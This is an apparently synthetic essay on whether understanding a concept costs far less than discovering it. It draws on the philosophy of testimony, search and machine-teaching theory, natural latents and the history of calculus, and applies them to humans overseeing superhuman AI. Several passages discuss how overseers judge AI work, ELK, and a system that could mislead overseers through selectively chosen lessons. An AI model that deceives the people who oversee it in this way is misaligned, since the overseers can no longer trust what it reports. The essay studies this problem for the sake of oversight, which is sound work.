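# Whether understanding a new concept is far cheaper than discovering it

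## The claim and the costs it compares

New concepts usually take more work to discover than to learn. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus over years in the late seventeenth century, building on decades of work by earlier mathematicians, and schools now teach the core of it to teenagers in a year or two. Many people conclude from this example that once someone has had an insight and explained it, others can learn it with a small fraction of the original effort. It is much less clear how small that fraction is, what it depends on, and whether the pattern holds outside school mathematics. These questions matter for education and economics, and also for AI safety, where researchers would like to know whether people could learn the concepts of a system more capable than they are.

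A concept here is a unit of knowledge that someone can apply beyond the cases in which they learned it. The derivative is a concept in this sense, unlike the year of Newton's birth.

The weak form of the claim is that learning an explained concept takes less effort than discovering it did. The strong form is that it takes orders of magnitude less, a hundredth or a thousandth as much. Skycak makes a typical version of the strong claim in *Why I'm So Against Discovery Learning*, writing that mathematics that occupied generations of geniuses takes a student about five years of explicit teaching, or little more than one year if the teaching is well optimised. He is arguing for a style of instruction, and he compares the labour of many people over centuries with that of one student, which makes the ratio look very large. His comparison includes no figure for the effort of discovery. An informal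 estimate for calculus alone puts the gap at a thousandfold, but it is only a gut guess.

Even the weak claim can fail. It should hold for a learner as able and well prepared as the discoverer, since she could ignore a bad explanation and repeat the search herself, but it may not hold for a weaker or less prepared learner. Discoverers are also sometimes lucky, and an idea that came to a specialist in an afternoon can take a beginner a year, most of it spent learning things the specialist already knew.

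### Three costs

There are three costs to consider, though the popular version of the claim compares only two. Discovery cost is the time, labour or computation spent finding a concept nobody had yet explained. Explanation cost is what it takes to put a concept that someone already has into a form others can learn from. Learning cost is what a learner then spends to understand the concept. It includes the cost of learning any prerequisites she lacks, meaning things she must understand before the explanation can work.

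Suppose a potter's glazes keep cracking. She spends 6,000 hours on trials before she can reliably prevent it, but she cannot explain how she does it, and when apprentices copy what they see her do, their glazes still crack. She then spends another 2,000 hours working out that she has been responding to how fast the kiln cools over one range of temperatures, and she draws a chart relating that rate to the kind of clay. An apprentice learns to use the chart in ten hours, and can then fire a clay she never showed him without the glaze cracking.

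If only the apprentice's hours count, discovery took 600 times as long as learning, and the strong claim holds easily. If the hours spent on the chart count too, the first apprentice's learning took 2,010 hours, about a third as long as discovery, and only the weak claim holds. Divided among a hundred apprentices, the chart adds twenty hours each, which brings the total to thirty hours each, and the strong claim holds again. An apprentice who can't read a graph would spend fifty hours learning from the same chart, forty of them on how to read a graph.

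Real explanations may often take as much effort to produce as the potter's. In their essay *Research Debt* (2017), Olah and Carter describe a trade-off between the energy people put into explaining an idea and the energy others need to understand it. They argue that explaining an idea well often means transforming it, not just polishing it, and they think this "can take just as much effort and deep understanding as the initial discovery". This is their judgement about research, and they give no measurements. If they are even roughly right, the effort needed to learn a concept depends partly on how well it is explained. The same idea can be much harder to learn from a hurried paper than from a good textbook, but someone has to put in the effort to write the textbook.

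The size of the audience also matters, because the explainer does the work once while every learner must do their own. Olah and Carter point out that in a group whose members all try to understand one another, the effort of explaining stays constant as the group grows, but the effort of understanding rises with each new member. At some size, people give up on understanding everyone and specialise.

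### Four grades of understanding

The effort needed to learn a concept also depends on what counts as having learned it. The philosopher Alison Hills proposes six abilities that someone has when she understands why a fact holds, and Morita (2024) quotes the list in full in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*. On Hills's account, she can follow another person's explanation of why the fact holds and explain it in her own words. She can infer the fact from the reason for it, and can give the reason when told the fact. She can also make both inferences in similar but not identical cases.

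This list already includes two levels of understanding: following each step of an explanation and applying the idea to a new case. Two further levels are judging someone else's use of the idea and extending it to something nobody has explained.

A chemical example that extends one of Morita's shows how they differ. An ammonia molecule is polar, meaning that one side carries more negative charge than the other, because its atoms form a pyramid. A student follows the explanation if she sees why the pulls on the electrons don't cancel in a pyramid. She applies it if she learns that the water molecule is bent and concludes that water is polar too. Suppose a classmate tells her that carbon dioxide must be polar because each of its bonds is. She can judge his use of the idea if she notices that he has forgotten the molecule's shape, which is straight, so the two pulls cancel. She extends the idea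 if she works out for herself how polarity should affect a liquid's boiling point.

An overseer, the person or group who decides whether to accept an AI system's work, needs to be able to judge someone else's use of the idea. Following the steps is not enough, as the classmate's easy-to-follow argument about carbon dioxide shows. The overseer does not need to be able to extend the idea, because producing new work is the AI's job. People probably do not always reach the grades in order, since some critics can spot a mistake they would have made themselves, but a person who cannot apply an idea will usually have trouble seeing when others misapply it. A transfer test, which gives a learner new cases to solve without help, therefore measures application directly and gives only indirect evidence about judging.

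Believing a correct report is different from all of these things. Morita imagines Alice, who reads in a chemistry textbook that the shape of the ammonia molecule makes it polar. She has good grounds for trusting the book and believes the sentence, and Morita grants that she knows it is true. She may still be unable to infer water's polarity from its bent shape. Some philosophers, including Sullivan, hold that knowledge requires cognitive abilities just as understanding does. Morita replies that Alice used an ability she already had, telling a reliable book from an unreliable one, and acquired no new one. This seems right, and it implies that a transfer test given before and after her reading would show no gain. She would also have believed a misprint with the same confidence. That is a serious problem for an overseer, because she has to judge whether the source is reliable.

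### Whether testimony can pass on understanding

Philosophers have long disputed whether being told something can give a person understanding, as it can give her knowledge. Linda Zagzebski and Hills say that it cannot. In a passage that Boyd quotes in *Testifying Understanding* (2015), Zagzebski allows only that "a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions that produce understanding" and hope that the student acquires it. One argument for this view is that understanding consists of abilities, which come from practice. Malfatti, in *On Understanding and Testimony* (2019), compares this to learning to swim, where a pupil may follow every word of the instructor's advice and trust him blindly but still has to get into the pool.

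Boyd replies that some understanding is easy, either for everyone or for a hearer with the right background. In an example adapted from his, a seasoned baseball fan who hasn't noticed who bats next wonders why the pitcher has deliberately let a strong hitter walk to first base. When someone tells her that the next batter is weak, she understands at once. A newcomer who hears the same sentence learns a fact about the batter but doesn't understand the walk. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, challenges the contrast with plain belief, because believing something on someone's word also takes work. The hearer must have the concepts in the sentence, interpret what the speaker means, and assess whether the speaker is credible. He also doubts that understanding consists of abilities at all, and thinks it more plausible that people have the abilities because they understand. That objection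 matters less for oversight, where we want people to have the abilities whether they make up understanding or result from it.

Malfatti accepts Boyd's easy cases and tries to explain the hard ones. She argues that a person understands a fact when it fits into their web of beliefs. It can fail to fit because they could not have derived it from their other beliefs, because it contradicts one of them, or because it is isolated and they can do nothing with it. Hearing the fact again solves none of these problems. The person has to add connections or give up a belief, and how much they must change depends on what they believed before. In the workshop abstract *Epistemic Authority and the Transmission of Understanding*, Malfatti and Findl go further and hold that speakers can transmit understanding, though under conditions that differ significantly from those for transmitting knowledge.

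The disagreement is partly about what counts as testimony. Hazlett complains that the pessimists picture a speaker who asserts a sentence and a hearer who believes it, whereas explaining often involves analogies, questions and argument back and forth. Others do not count such exchanges as testimony. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, report Tobias Steinig's view that passing on reasons belongs to argument or instruction. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, herself distinguishes two methods of teaching, "transmission", which gives second-hand knowledge, and "propagation", which gives first-hand knowledge. So the pessimists accept that teaching works but deny that hearing and believing are enough, which means that learning takes more work than listening. In Boyd's cases, the learner has every prerequisite and needs to do almost no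 extra work. Both views are compatible with the strong claim, but neither establishes it.

One of Hazlett's arguments for testimonial understanding ought to worry an overseer. He observes that when a person understands something through another's explanation, her understanding may depend on the explainer's credibility. If someone challenges her, she refers them to the explainer, and if the explanation proves wrong, she is entitled to blame him. Such a person can have a satisfying picture of how everything fits together without any independent grounds for it. She is better off than Alice because she can follow the steps, but she could not yet detect an error in the explanation.

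### What cheap learning would mean for the oversight of AI

A superhuman AI is a system that outperforms the best people in some domain, which may be as narrow as chess. Its overseers cannot check its work by doing the work themselves. They can accept it on the system's track record, which puts them in the same position as Alice with her textbook. If learning takes little effort, they can instead learn the concepts the system relied on and then judge work they could not have produced. People often do this with human discoveries. An engineering student can find the mistake in a colleague's integral although she would never have invented integration. If learning the system's concepts took nearly as much effort as discovering them, overseers would need abilities similar to the system's, or a great deal of time, and this form of oversight would fail.

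Whether understanding a concept takes far less effort than discovering it could depend on the effort of explaining it. Teachers have had three centuries to improve how they present calculus, and millions of students have benefited from that work. Nobody has yet worked out how to teach a concept that an AI system found last week, and perhaps a dozen overseers need to learn it. The system might write the explanation itself, which would replace human labour with computation. But the overseers would then be learning from the system they are supposed to judge, and would need some reason to think that it reports what it knows. This is the problem behind the ELK report (short for "eliciting latent knowledge").

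Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, disagree more broadly about whether checking work is easier than producing it. Paul Christiano thinks it generally is, and John Wentworth thinks this is badly wrong. Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* traces the common intuition to NP, roughly the class of computational problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the intuition assumes what it is meant to show. As a counterexample, he notes that writing a program that halts is trivial, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it halts. Christiano answered that a person who delegates work can send back anything too obscure to check, and that other AI systems can point out flaws, which are then usually easy to confirm. A reply in the same exchange was that an adversary will look for the flaws that fool the checker. Wentworth's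 *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives an everyday example. He says that most of the goods in his house have faults, visible on close study, that he would have paid to avoid, and that he missed them when buying because he did not know what to pay attention to.

Christiano and Wentworth compare the effort of checking a piece of work with the effort of producing it. The claim about learning compares the effort of understanding a concept with the effort of discovering it, and it concerns whether a checker can become a better one. Either gap in effort can exist without the other. Anyone who can multiply can confirm the factors of a large number without learning how somebody found them, and a programmer who has quickly and thoroughly learned what makes software secure may still miss one hole in a million lines of code. Both comparisons apply to Wentworth's shopping example. Part of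 his trouble in the shop was that he lacked certain concepts, and if those are easy to learn, that part is easy to fix. They would help him less against a seller who deliberately hides faults.

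## What theory says about searching, telling and learning

The simplest argument for a large gap compares finding an item in a long list with naming it. Suppose a list has 2^L items, exactly one of them is right, and a searcher can only test them one at a time. On average she needs about 2^(L-1) trials, half the list. Someone who knows the answer can name it in L bits, because L binary digits are enough to give every item its own number. With L = 40, the list has about 1.1 trillion items and the search takes about 550 billion trials, or more than 17,000 years at one trial per second. The message is 40 bits long, about five typed characters.

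If a searcher learns nothing from a wrong guess except that it was wrong, every bit added to L doubles the search and lengthens the message by one bit, so the gap has no upper limit. This may be why the strong claim seems obvious to many people. The gap shrinks when wrong guesses reveal more. Suppose the 40 bits are the settings of 40 switches on a lock. If the lock reacts only when every switch is right, she needs about 550 billion trials on average. If it clicks whenever a block of ten switches is right, she can solve the four blocks separately, at an average of about 512 trials each, or roughly 2,050 in all. If every switch clicks on its own, she needs at most 40 trials, and finding the combination takes no more steps than hearing it read out.

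Scientists usually get some feedback of this kind. A half-right theory predicts some results correctly, and a failed proof may still settle a special case. The more feedback a problem gives, the smaller the gap. We can't tell how much feedback there was from the length of the finished idea.

Receiving the message is also not enough to learn a concept. The searcher can confirm with one trial that the item is right, but like Alice with her chemistry textbook, she still doesn't know why. And she can't interpret the 40 bits unless she has the same list in the same order as the sender.

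### Levin's universal search

The computer scientist Leonid Levin published a general form of this search in 1973 and returns to it in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022). His searcher goes through all the computer programs that might print a solution, rather than a list, in order of a score that adds the program's length in bits to the logarithm of its running time. In about 2^k steps, she generates and checks every solution that programs with a score of at most k can print. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes the same method as running all programs at once and giving each program of l bits a fraction 2^-l of the computing time. If a program of l bits prints the solution in t steps, the search takes about 2^l × t steps. For a 40-bit program that runs for a thousand steps, the search takes about 10^15 steps, whereas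 someone who receives the program reads 40 bits and runs it for a thousand steps.

No other method can beat Levin's by more than a constant factor, but the constant may be enormous. *The New AI* writes it as 1/P, where P is the weight the searcher gave the right program before she began. If a specialist's background raises P from one in 2^40 to one in 2^20, her search falls from about a trillion candidates to about a million. If the person explaining shares that background, the message shrinks from 40 bits to 20. Shared background therefore makes the search a million times shorter but only halves the message, so the gap between them is smallest among people who have the most knowledge in common. A specialist who makes a discovery in an afternoon may have had few candidates left to try, because earlier workers had done the work of eliminating the rest.

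Levin doubts that the constant is huge for people. He notes that people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem with brains that evolved for jumping in trees, so he suspects they have efficient and fairly universal guessing methods built in. These methods would need a very economical internal language, because every wasted bit in a program doubles the search. He sees a sign of such a language in people's broad agreement about which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome, though he calls this "just a feeling". If he is right, estimates based on blind search greatly overstate how much work human discoveries take.

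The method also needs solutions that the searcher can check quickly. Factoring a number meets this requirement, but a new idea in medicine may take years of trials to test. Slow checks don't change the ratio of discovery time to learning time, since the searcher has to run many checks and the learner only one. But they make learning take longer for anyone who won't take the answer on trust.

Levin adds that shorter proofs may be much harder to find than longer ones. A search in his order stops at the solution that is easiest to find, which may not be the easiest to read. If it isn't, someone has to search further for a shorter version, and that search is part of the work of explaining the solution.

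### Teaching by examples

A teacher often cannot simply name a concept. A geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock at a glance has no way to transfer her judgement directly, so she picks out samples and shows them to her students. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, put this kind of teaching into mathematics. In their model a concept is a rule that sorts every item in some collection into positive and negative. The learner starts with a class of possible concepts, and the teacher shows her labelled items until only the right concept fits them all. The teaching dimension of the class is the length of the shortest sufficient lesson for whichever concept in the class is hardest to teach:

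TD(C) = max over concepts c in C of (length of the shortest lesson that only c fits).

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) works through the standard example, a threshold on a line. Suppose an alloy is hard below some temperature between 0 and 100 degrees and soft above it. A learner wants to find that temperature to within a tenth of a degree, which is an error ε of 0.001 of the range.

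| How the learner gets her examples | Growth with the error ε | Examples for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples at random temperatures | 1/ε | about 1,000 |
| Samples at temperatures she chooses | log(1/ε) | about 10 |
| Samples a teacher chooses | constant | 2 |

If the learner is given n random samples, they lie on average 1/n of the range apart, and she can only narrow the threshold down to the gap it falls in. If she chooses the temperatures herself, each test at the middle of the remaining range halves it, so ten tests divide the range by 1,024. A teacher who knows the threshold is 61.3 shows her one hard sample at 61.25 and one soft sample at 61.35.

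For an error of one in a thousand, teaching takes about 500 times fewer examples than random sampling but only five times fewer than well-chosen experiments. For an error of one in a million, random sampling takes about a million examples, well-chosen experiments take 20 and teaching takes 2. Discoverers do choose their experiments, at least in part, so the comparison with random sampling overstates the advantage of teaching. Counting examples instead of bits overstates it further. Each of the ten experiments gives the learner one bit, "hard" or "soft", while the teacher has to write her two temperatures precisely enough to fix the threshold to one part in a thousand, which takes at least ten bits. In bits, the teacher has no advantage over the learner who halves the range, though teaching saves the learner the labour of the experiments.

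The two examples also give only an approximate answer. *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (2020) notes that infinitely many thresholds on a continuous line fit any finite set of examples, so the teaching dimension for exact learning is infinite. Two examples can teach the exact threshold only to particular learners, such as one that always places it halfway between the nearest hard and soft samples.

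Teaching helps more when the learner would otherwise waste effort on things that don't matter. For example, a machine might have 100 switches and a lamp that lights only when three particular switches are all on. The learner knows that certain switches must all be on, but not how many or which ones. Goldman and Kearns showed that a teacher of such a rule needs one more example than the number of relevant switches, so four here. She first turns on only those three, and the lamp lights, which shows that no others are needed. Then she turns off each of the three in turn, leaving the other two on, and the lamp goes dark each time. A learner working alone could start with every switch on and test them one by one, which takes about 100 trials, or turn off whole groups and finish in two dozen or so. The teacher would still need only four examples if the machine had 10,000 switches.

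In other cases a teacher can be no help. Suppose there are 500 closed boxes and at most one contains a coin. If the coin is in box 212, the teacher only has to open that box. If no box contains a coin, she has to open all 500, just as the learner would have without her, because each empty box rules out only one possibility. If the learner had known that one of the boxes held a coin, one example would always have been enough. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever a class is as hard to teach as its size allows, removing one concept brings its teaching dimension down to one. The number of examples a teacher needs therefore depends heavily on which alternatives the learner considers possible.

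Many of the things an overseer wants to know resemble the case of the empty boxes. For example, a handful of sample lines can't establish that a million lines of code contain no security hole. A teacher who can do more than show examples may be able to do better. If the coin is heavy, she can weigh all the boxes at once, and a learner who knows what the boxes weigh empty needs to see only that one weighing. A good proof also covers every case with one argument, but it works only if the learner understands the argument.

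Finding the best lesson can also be a hard search. Goldman and Kearns show that choosing the shortest set of examples is equivalent to the minimum cover problem, which asks how to cover a set of objects with as few of the available groups as possible. That problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, although a simple greedy method gets within a logarithmic factor of the shortest answer. Even the shortest lesson can be too long to teach. Servedio (2001) proved in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that some formulas of modest length have an exponential teaching dimension. A teacher could write such a formula on a page but could not convey it by examples to a learner who considers all formulas of that kind. This is one reason most real explanations have to mix statements with examples.

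### When the assumptions fail

These results assume that the learner can already represent the concept, that she and the teacher share a code, and that the teacher knows how she will respond to a lesson. These assumptions hold only roughly in a classroom, and any of them could be badly wrong between people and a machine that uses unfamiliar concepts.

Suppose the alloy is soft only between 61.3 and 75 degrees. A learner who considers only single thresholds sees the hard sample at 61.25 and the soft one at 61.35, and concludes that the alloy is soft all the way up to 100. If the teacher adds a hard sample at 80 degrees, no single threshold fits the samples, so she has to distrust one of them or consider other kinds of rule. Once she considers bands as well as thresholds, four examples are enough, two at each edge, but the theory doesn't measure how hard it is to get her to consider bands.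 As is usual in the field, *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (2020) assumes that the right rule is already among the learner's hypotheses. Most of the difficulty of learning a really new concept may lie in adding the right rule to those hypotheses. In an old dispute over whether people can do this by learning at all, the philosopher Jerry Fodor said they can't and the psychologist Susan Carey said they can.

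If a teacher and learner agree beforehand on a secret code, one example is enough to teach any concept. Goldman and Kearns call this collusion and rule it out. Zhu and colleagues describe how the two could number all the concepts and all the items, and agree that showing item seven means concept seven, whatever label the item carries. The learner would have done all the real work earlier, when she learned the numbered list. Technical vocabulary works like this between experts. One word can convey a theorem to somebody who spent a year learning what the word means. If the learner has no such list, the teacher must describe the concept in terms she does know or teach her the list first, which is worthwhile when many later messages will use it.

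A mismatch in codes makes teaching take more work, but doesn't always make it useless. In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied machine teachers and learners that represented the same items by different features, where the teacher could not fully observe the learner's state. The teacher used exams to estimate what the learner had learned and to choose the next examples. They proved that the learner could still converge faster than without a teacher. The exams add work, and a teacher can set them only if she knows what a right answer from the learner looks like.

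A teacher who misjudges how a learner updates can lead it to a confident wrong answer. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a learner estimates the slope of a line through the origin, but its rule shrinks the estimate towards zero to guard against noisy data. The true slope is 1. To offset the shrinkage, the teacher shows a point at x = 1 and y = 2, twice as high as the true line. A learner that shrinks the estimate by the amount she expected arrives at 1. One that shrinks it more arrives at 2/3 and cannot detect the error from the lesson. A teacher who must give the same lesson to learners that shrink by different amounts generally cannot teach all of them perfectly.

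A teacher who cannot watch the learner's progress is at a further disadvantage. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (2018) describes a problem, teaching the position of rectangles, in which such a teacher has to go through the candidate examples one by one because she doesn't know which hypothesis the learner has moved to. With feedback, she could halve the range each time, so a thousand candidates would take about ten examples instead of about a thousand. A writer whose explanation includes no questions or exercises has the same disadvantage.

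Lessons can be much shorter if the learner also knows something about the teacher. Zhu and colleagues describe models in which the learner expects helpful examples and draws conclusions from what the teacher chose to show. In the case of the boxes, a learner who is shown an empty box could reason that a helpful teacher would have opened the box with the coin if there had been one. She then needs one example instead of 500 to learn that there is no coin. But this inference is reliable only if the teacher is honest. A teacher who wants to hide the coin can open any other box, and that single example will fool her. An overseer who learns from the system she is judging therefore gets the least protection from the shortest lessons.

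### Truths with no short explanation

Some things have no short explanation, whatever the learner already knows. There are 2^L strings of L bits but only 2^L - 1 shorter strings to describe them with, so at least one string has no description shorter than itself. By the same count, fewer than one string in 1,024 has a description that saves more than ten bits, so almost no long string can be compressed much.

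Suppose a forest has a million kinds of mushroom and nothing about a mushroom's look, smell or habitat predicts whether it is poisonous. A discoverer has to test every kind. Telling someone the results takes about a million bits if poisonous and harmless kinds are about equally common, and she must memorise them all. She is spared the testing, but her work still grows as fast as the discoverer's with the number of kinds. In this pure case, she has arguably learned a list rather than a concept, since the results tell her nothing about a new kind of mushroom. Mixed cases, where a rule covers most items but has a long tail of exceptions, are harder. If a machine's skill comes mainly from knowing the exceptions, a person could learn the rule quickly and still perform far worse than the machine.

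In any consistent formal system that contains ordinary arithmetic, some theorems can be stated briefly, but even their shortest proofs are vastly longer. If a computable formula could give an upper limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof from the length of its statement, a computer could decide whether any statement was a theorem by checking every possible proof up to that limit. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this, so no such formula exists. Adding axioms can sometimes shorten a proof drastically, but the learner then needs a reason to accept them. Nobody knows how many of the theorems that interest mathematicians have such long proofs.

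### Translating one agent's concepts into another's

Two minds that learn from experience can make the same predictions but have different ontologies, or sets of basic concepts for representing the world. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's ontology. They treat a concept as a latent variable, a quantity that appears in an agent's model of the world but that the agent doesn't observe directly.

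A natural latent is a latent variable with two properties, which Wentworth and Lorell call mediation and redundancy. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container, once the gas has settled to an even temperature. Temperature mediates between two small regions some distance apart because, once someone knows it, the exact motion of the molecules in one region gives no further information about their motion in the other. It is redundant because she can work it out from either region alone.

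Now suppose that an engineer thinks in terms of temperature and a machine uses some other variable. Suppose too that they make the same predictions about the two regions, and that the machine's variable also mediates between the regions. Wentworth and Lorell prove that temperature must then be a function of the machine's variable, so anyone who knew the value of that variable could in principle compute the temperature. This is because the machine's variable must contain all the information the two regions share, and that information includes the temperature, since either region alone is enough to determine it.

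They also prove the converse, that among variables that mediate, only natural latents have this guarantee. The machine might use the complete state of either region as its variable, since each mediates trivially. The guarantee holds for the engineer's concept in both cases only if each region alone is enough to reveal that concept.

Small departures from mediation and redundancy weaken the theorem only slightly. In a worked example, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads, and a second batch of 1,000 nearly always gives the same answer. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's true bias can infer that answer with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. However, a small disagreement in prediction can leave two agents with very different natural latents. *Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* describes two agents watching a million-bit channel.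 One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of one in 2^50. About 50 bits of evidence would move either agent to the other's view, so their predictions are close by the standard measure. Yet one agent's natural latent contains a million bits of information about the channel, and the other's contains none.

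In the discussion there, one commenter doubts that people and real AI systems differ in this way, since both would keep the two hypotheses separate and try to find out which was true. That may be so, but the assumption that both make the same predictions is the one most likely to fail with a superhuman AI, because such a system outperforms people partly by predicting what they cannot. A reader of the forum version of the paper, also titled *Natural latents*, hoped that people's concepts would at least map approximately onto those of a superintelligence wherever it predicts only slightly better than people do. The reply was that the theorems do not always hold when predictions agree only approximately, although a variant of them does.

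The theorem concerns concepts that an agent already has. It guarantees that the engineer's idea of temperature has a counterpart somewhere in the machine. For a natural latent in the machine, it guarantees a counterpart in her model only if her model already accounts for everything that connects the two regions, so it doesn't cover a concept that would explain something she cannot yet explain. The theorem also doesn't limit how long the (function relating the two) takes to find or compute, which can be very long. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents must still do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

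They do offer one everyday reason to expect that learning a concept from someone else is easy. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of picking out possible meanings before they heard the word. This fits the earlier point about codes, that telling is easy when the learner already has the concept and lacks only its name. It is uncertain whether people already have the concepts that an advanced machine would name. *An ontology of representations* argues that where AI systems share concepts, they have converged on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories record it. If so, the agreement seen so far may not extend to systems that learn from other kinds of data.

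### Whether some concepts are out of reach

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, who can understand anything that anyone can explain. He reasons from the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. He thinks the same holds for minds that can create explanations, and that people can make up for a lack of speed or memory with notes and machines.

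The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view in "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?" (1989). He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. He says monkeys are closed to the idea of an electron, and he suspects that people are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys cannot understand the question about electrons either, whereas people can ask about consciousness. The objection weakens McGinn's analogy, but people may be able to state a question without being able to understand its answer.

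This dispute is about what is possible, while the claim about learning is about how much time and effort it takes. Deutsch's view sets no upper limit on either. To use his own comparison with computers, a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out every step of a large language model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, producing one word or word fragment takes roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions, and at one per second she would need more than 6,000 years. She still wouldn't understand the model, as Deutsch would agree, because following a program is different from having an explanation. The explanation, if there is one, might take an afternoon to learn or a thousand years, and both would be consistent with universality. Because people can hold only so much in mind at once, that difference matters in practice.

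Deutsch also holds, following Karl Popper, that people never simply receive an idea from someone else. They guess at what the speaker means and correct their guesses. If this is right, learning is itself a search, and a good explanation shortens it by giving the learner feedback on partial answers, as in the lock whose switches click one by one. Learning would then normally take less effort than discovery, but how much less would depend on how much feedback the explanation supplies.

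McGinn's view implies that no amount of effort would let a person learn a concept that is closed to human minds, but it implies nothing in particular about how much effort other concepts take. If only people made discoveries, this would hardly matter here, because nobody would have discovered a closed concept. But on his account a concept is closed relative to a kind of mind, so a machine might discover, with finite effort, a concept that no person could ever learn. Discovering that concept would then be easier than learning it, the reverse of the usual gap.

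An overseer who has spent a month on a machine's explanation and still doesn't understand it cannot tell from the failure alone whether the concept is slow to learn or beyond her ability to understand. If it is only slow to learn, more time, better notes or a different explanation will help. If it is beyond her, none of these will help, and she can only judge the system by its track record.

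## What calculus and industrial inventions cost to learn and copy

In theory, the ratio between the effort of discovering a concept and the effort of learning it could be almost anything, so we need actual cases to see how large the gap usually is. People usually choose calculus. Economists have also measured what firms spend to copy one another's products, and their figures suggest a much smaller gap.

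### How mathematicians found calculus and learned to explain it

The two main problems in calculus are finding how steep a curve is at a point and finding the area beneath it. Mathematicians could solve many cases of both before Newton. Archimedes found the area of a slice of a parabola in the third century BC. By the 1630s Bonaventura Cavalieri had a method for areas and Pierre de Fermat had one for slopes, and by 1670 James Gregory and Isaac Barrow had each published a geometrical proof that the two problems are inverses. But mathematicians still needed different methods for different kinds of curve.

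Newton worked out a small set of general rules for calculus between 1664 and 1666, after teaching himself from books by Descartes and Wallis. Leibniz, who knew little advanced mathematics when he came to Paris in 1672, had his own version by late 1675, including the symbols d and ∫ that students still use. Two people reached the same result about ten years apart, which suggests that their predecessors had already done most of the work.

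Newton showed manuscripts to friends but published no full account until 1704, so most of Europe learned calculus from Leibniz. Leibniz's first paper on it, in 1684, was about six pages long and gave rules with almost no justification. Johann Bernoulli later called it an enigma rather than an explanation, though he also recalled that he and his brother Jakob had understood it in a few days. It may have taken them longer. Jakob wrote to Leibniz for help in 1687, heard nothing until 1690 because Leibniz was travelling, and published his first solution by the new method that year. Johann then gave paid lessons to the Marquis de l'Hôpital, who turned them into the first textbook of differential calculus in 1696.

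People could now learn the rules from a book, but nobody could properly explain why they worked. The philosopher George Berkeley pointed this out in *The Analyst* (1734). To find how fast x² grows, Newton let x increase by a small amount o. The square then grows by 2xo + o², and dividing by o gives 2x + o. Newton then let o vanish, which left the correct answer, 2x. Berkeley objected that Newton had divided by o, which requires that o not be zero, and then treated it as zero. He accepted the answers but thought they came out right because two errors cancelled. In the terms used earlier, mathematicians could apply calculus to new cases long before they could answer a competent critic of it.

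Augustin-Louis Cauchy based calculus on limits in 1821, and Karl Weierstrass gave the definition its modern form in lectures a few decades later. On this definition, the ratio 2x + o has the limit 2x because, for any margin of error a critic names, the ratio stays within that margin of 2x for every nonzero o close enough to zero. If the critic names 0.001, any nonzero o within 0.001 of zero will do. Nobody has to set o to zero, so Berkeley's objection fails.

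Some of this work was further discovery rather than explanation of what Newton and Leibniz had found, since the precise limit was a new concept that neither man had. Most school courses leave out the precise limit or give it one sentence, and teach the rules with an informal picture of why they work. So a teenager who has finished such a course has learned less than a modern mathematician means by calculus, and much less than Newton knew.

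More routine work made the rules easy to learn. Leonhard Euler reorganised the subject around functions in the mid-eighteenth century, and many authors wrote textbooks and exercises. British mathematicians mostly kept Newton's dot notation until a group of Cambridge students campaigned for Leibniz's in the 1810s. Calculus took more than two centuries after Leibniz's paper to reach ordinary classrooms. France introduced it in its lycées in 1902, reformers led by Felix Klein recommended it for German schools in 1905, and it became a common high-school course in the United States only after the Advanced Placement programme began in the 1950s.

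### Recalculating the thousandfold estimate

The informal thousandfold estimate compares inventing calculus with learning it from a textbook refined over centuries. The person who made it was guessing, but meant the number seriously. Nobody recorded the hours, so any check must rest on assumptions, and the ones below are rough.

Suppose a student spends 300 hours on a one-year calculus course, half in class and half on homework, after spending 2,000 hours on the mathematics she needed first, from arithmetic to trigonometry. Suppose Newton worked on calculus for two and a half years at 2,000 hours a year, or 5,000 hours, which is probably an overestimate because he was also working on optics and mechanics. Suppose also that twenty predecessors each spent 10,000 hours on work that contributed, and that for every useful hour, including Newton's, people spent three more on attempts that led nowhere.

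| What counts as discovery | Hours | Ratio to the course alone (300 hours) | Ratio to the course and earlier schooling (2,300 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's own work | 5,000 | 17 | 2 |
| Newton and his predecessors | 205,000 | 680 | 90 |
| The same, with failed attempts | 820,000 | 2,700 | 360 |

The thousandfold estimate is within this range, but the highest ratio is more than a thousand times the lowest. We only get a ratio of a thousand if we count several decades of work by many people as time spent on discovery and leave the student's schooling out of the time spent learning. If we count schooling for the student, we should also count it for Newton, and adding 2,000 hours to his total gives a ratio of about three.

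The table also compares Newton, one of the ablest mathematicians in history, with an ordinary teenager. The teenager would probably never have found calculus alone, so her ratio of discovery time to learning time has no obvious upper limit. Newton might have needed only 50 hours with a modern textbook, which would make his ratio 100. The Bernoullis come closest to a real test of how quickly able people learn calculus, though they had a very poor explanation to work from. Discovery took 100 times as long as learning if Johann's "few days" came to 50 hours, but less than twice as long if the brothers really needed the three years from 1687 to 1690, at 1,000 hours a year each.

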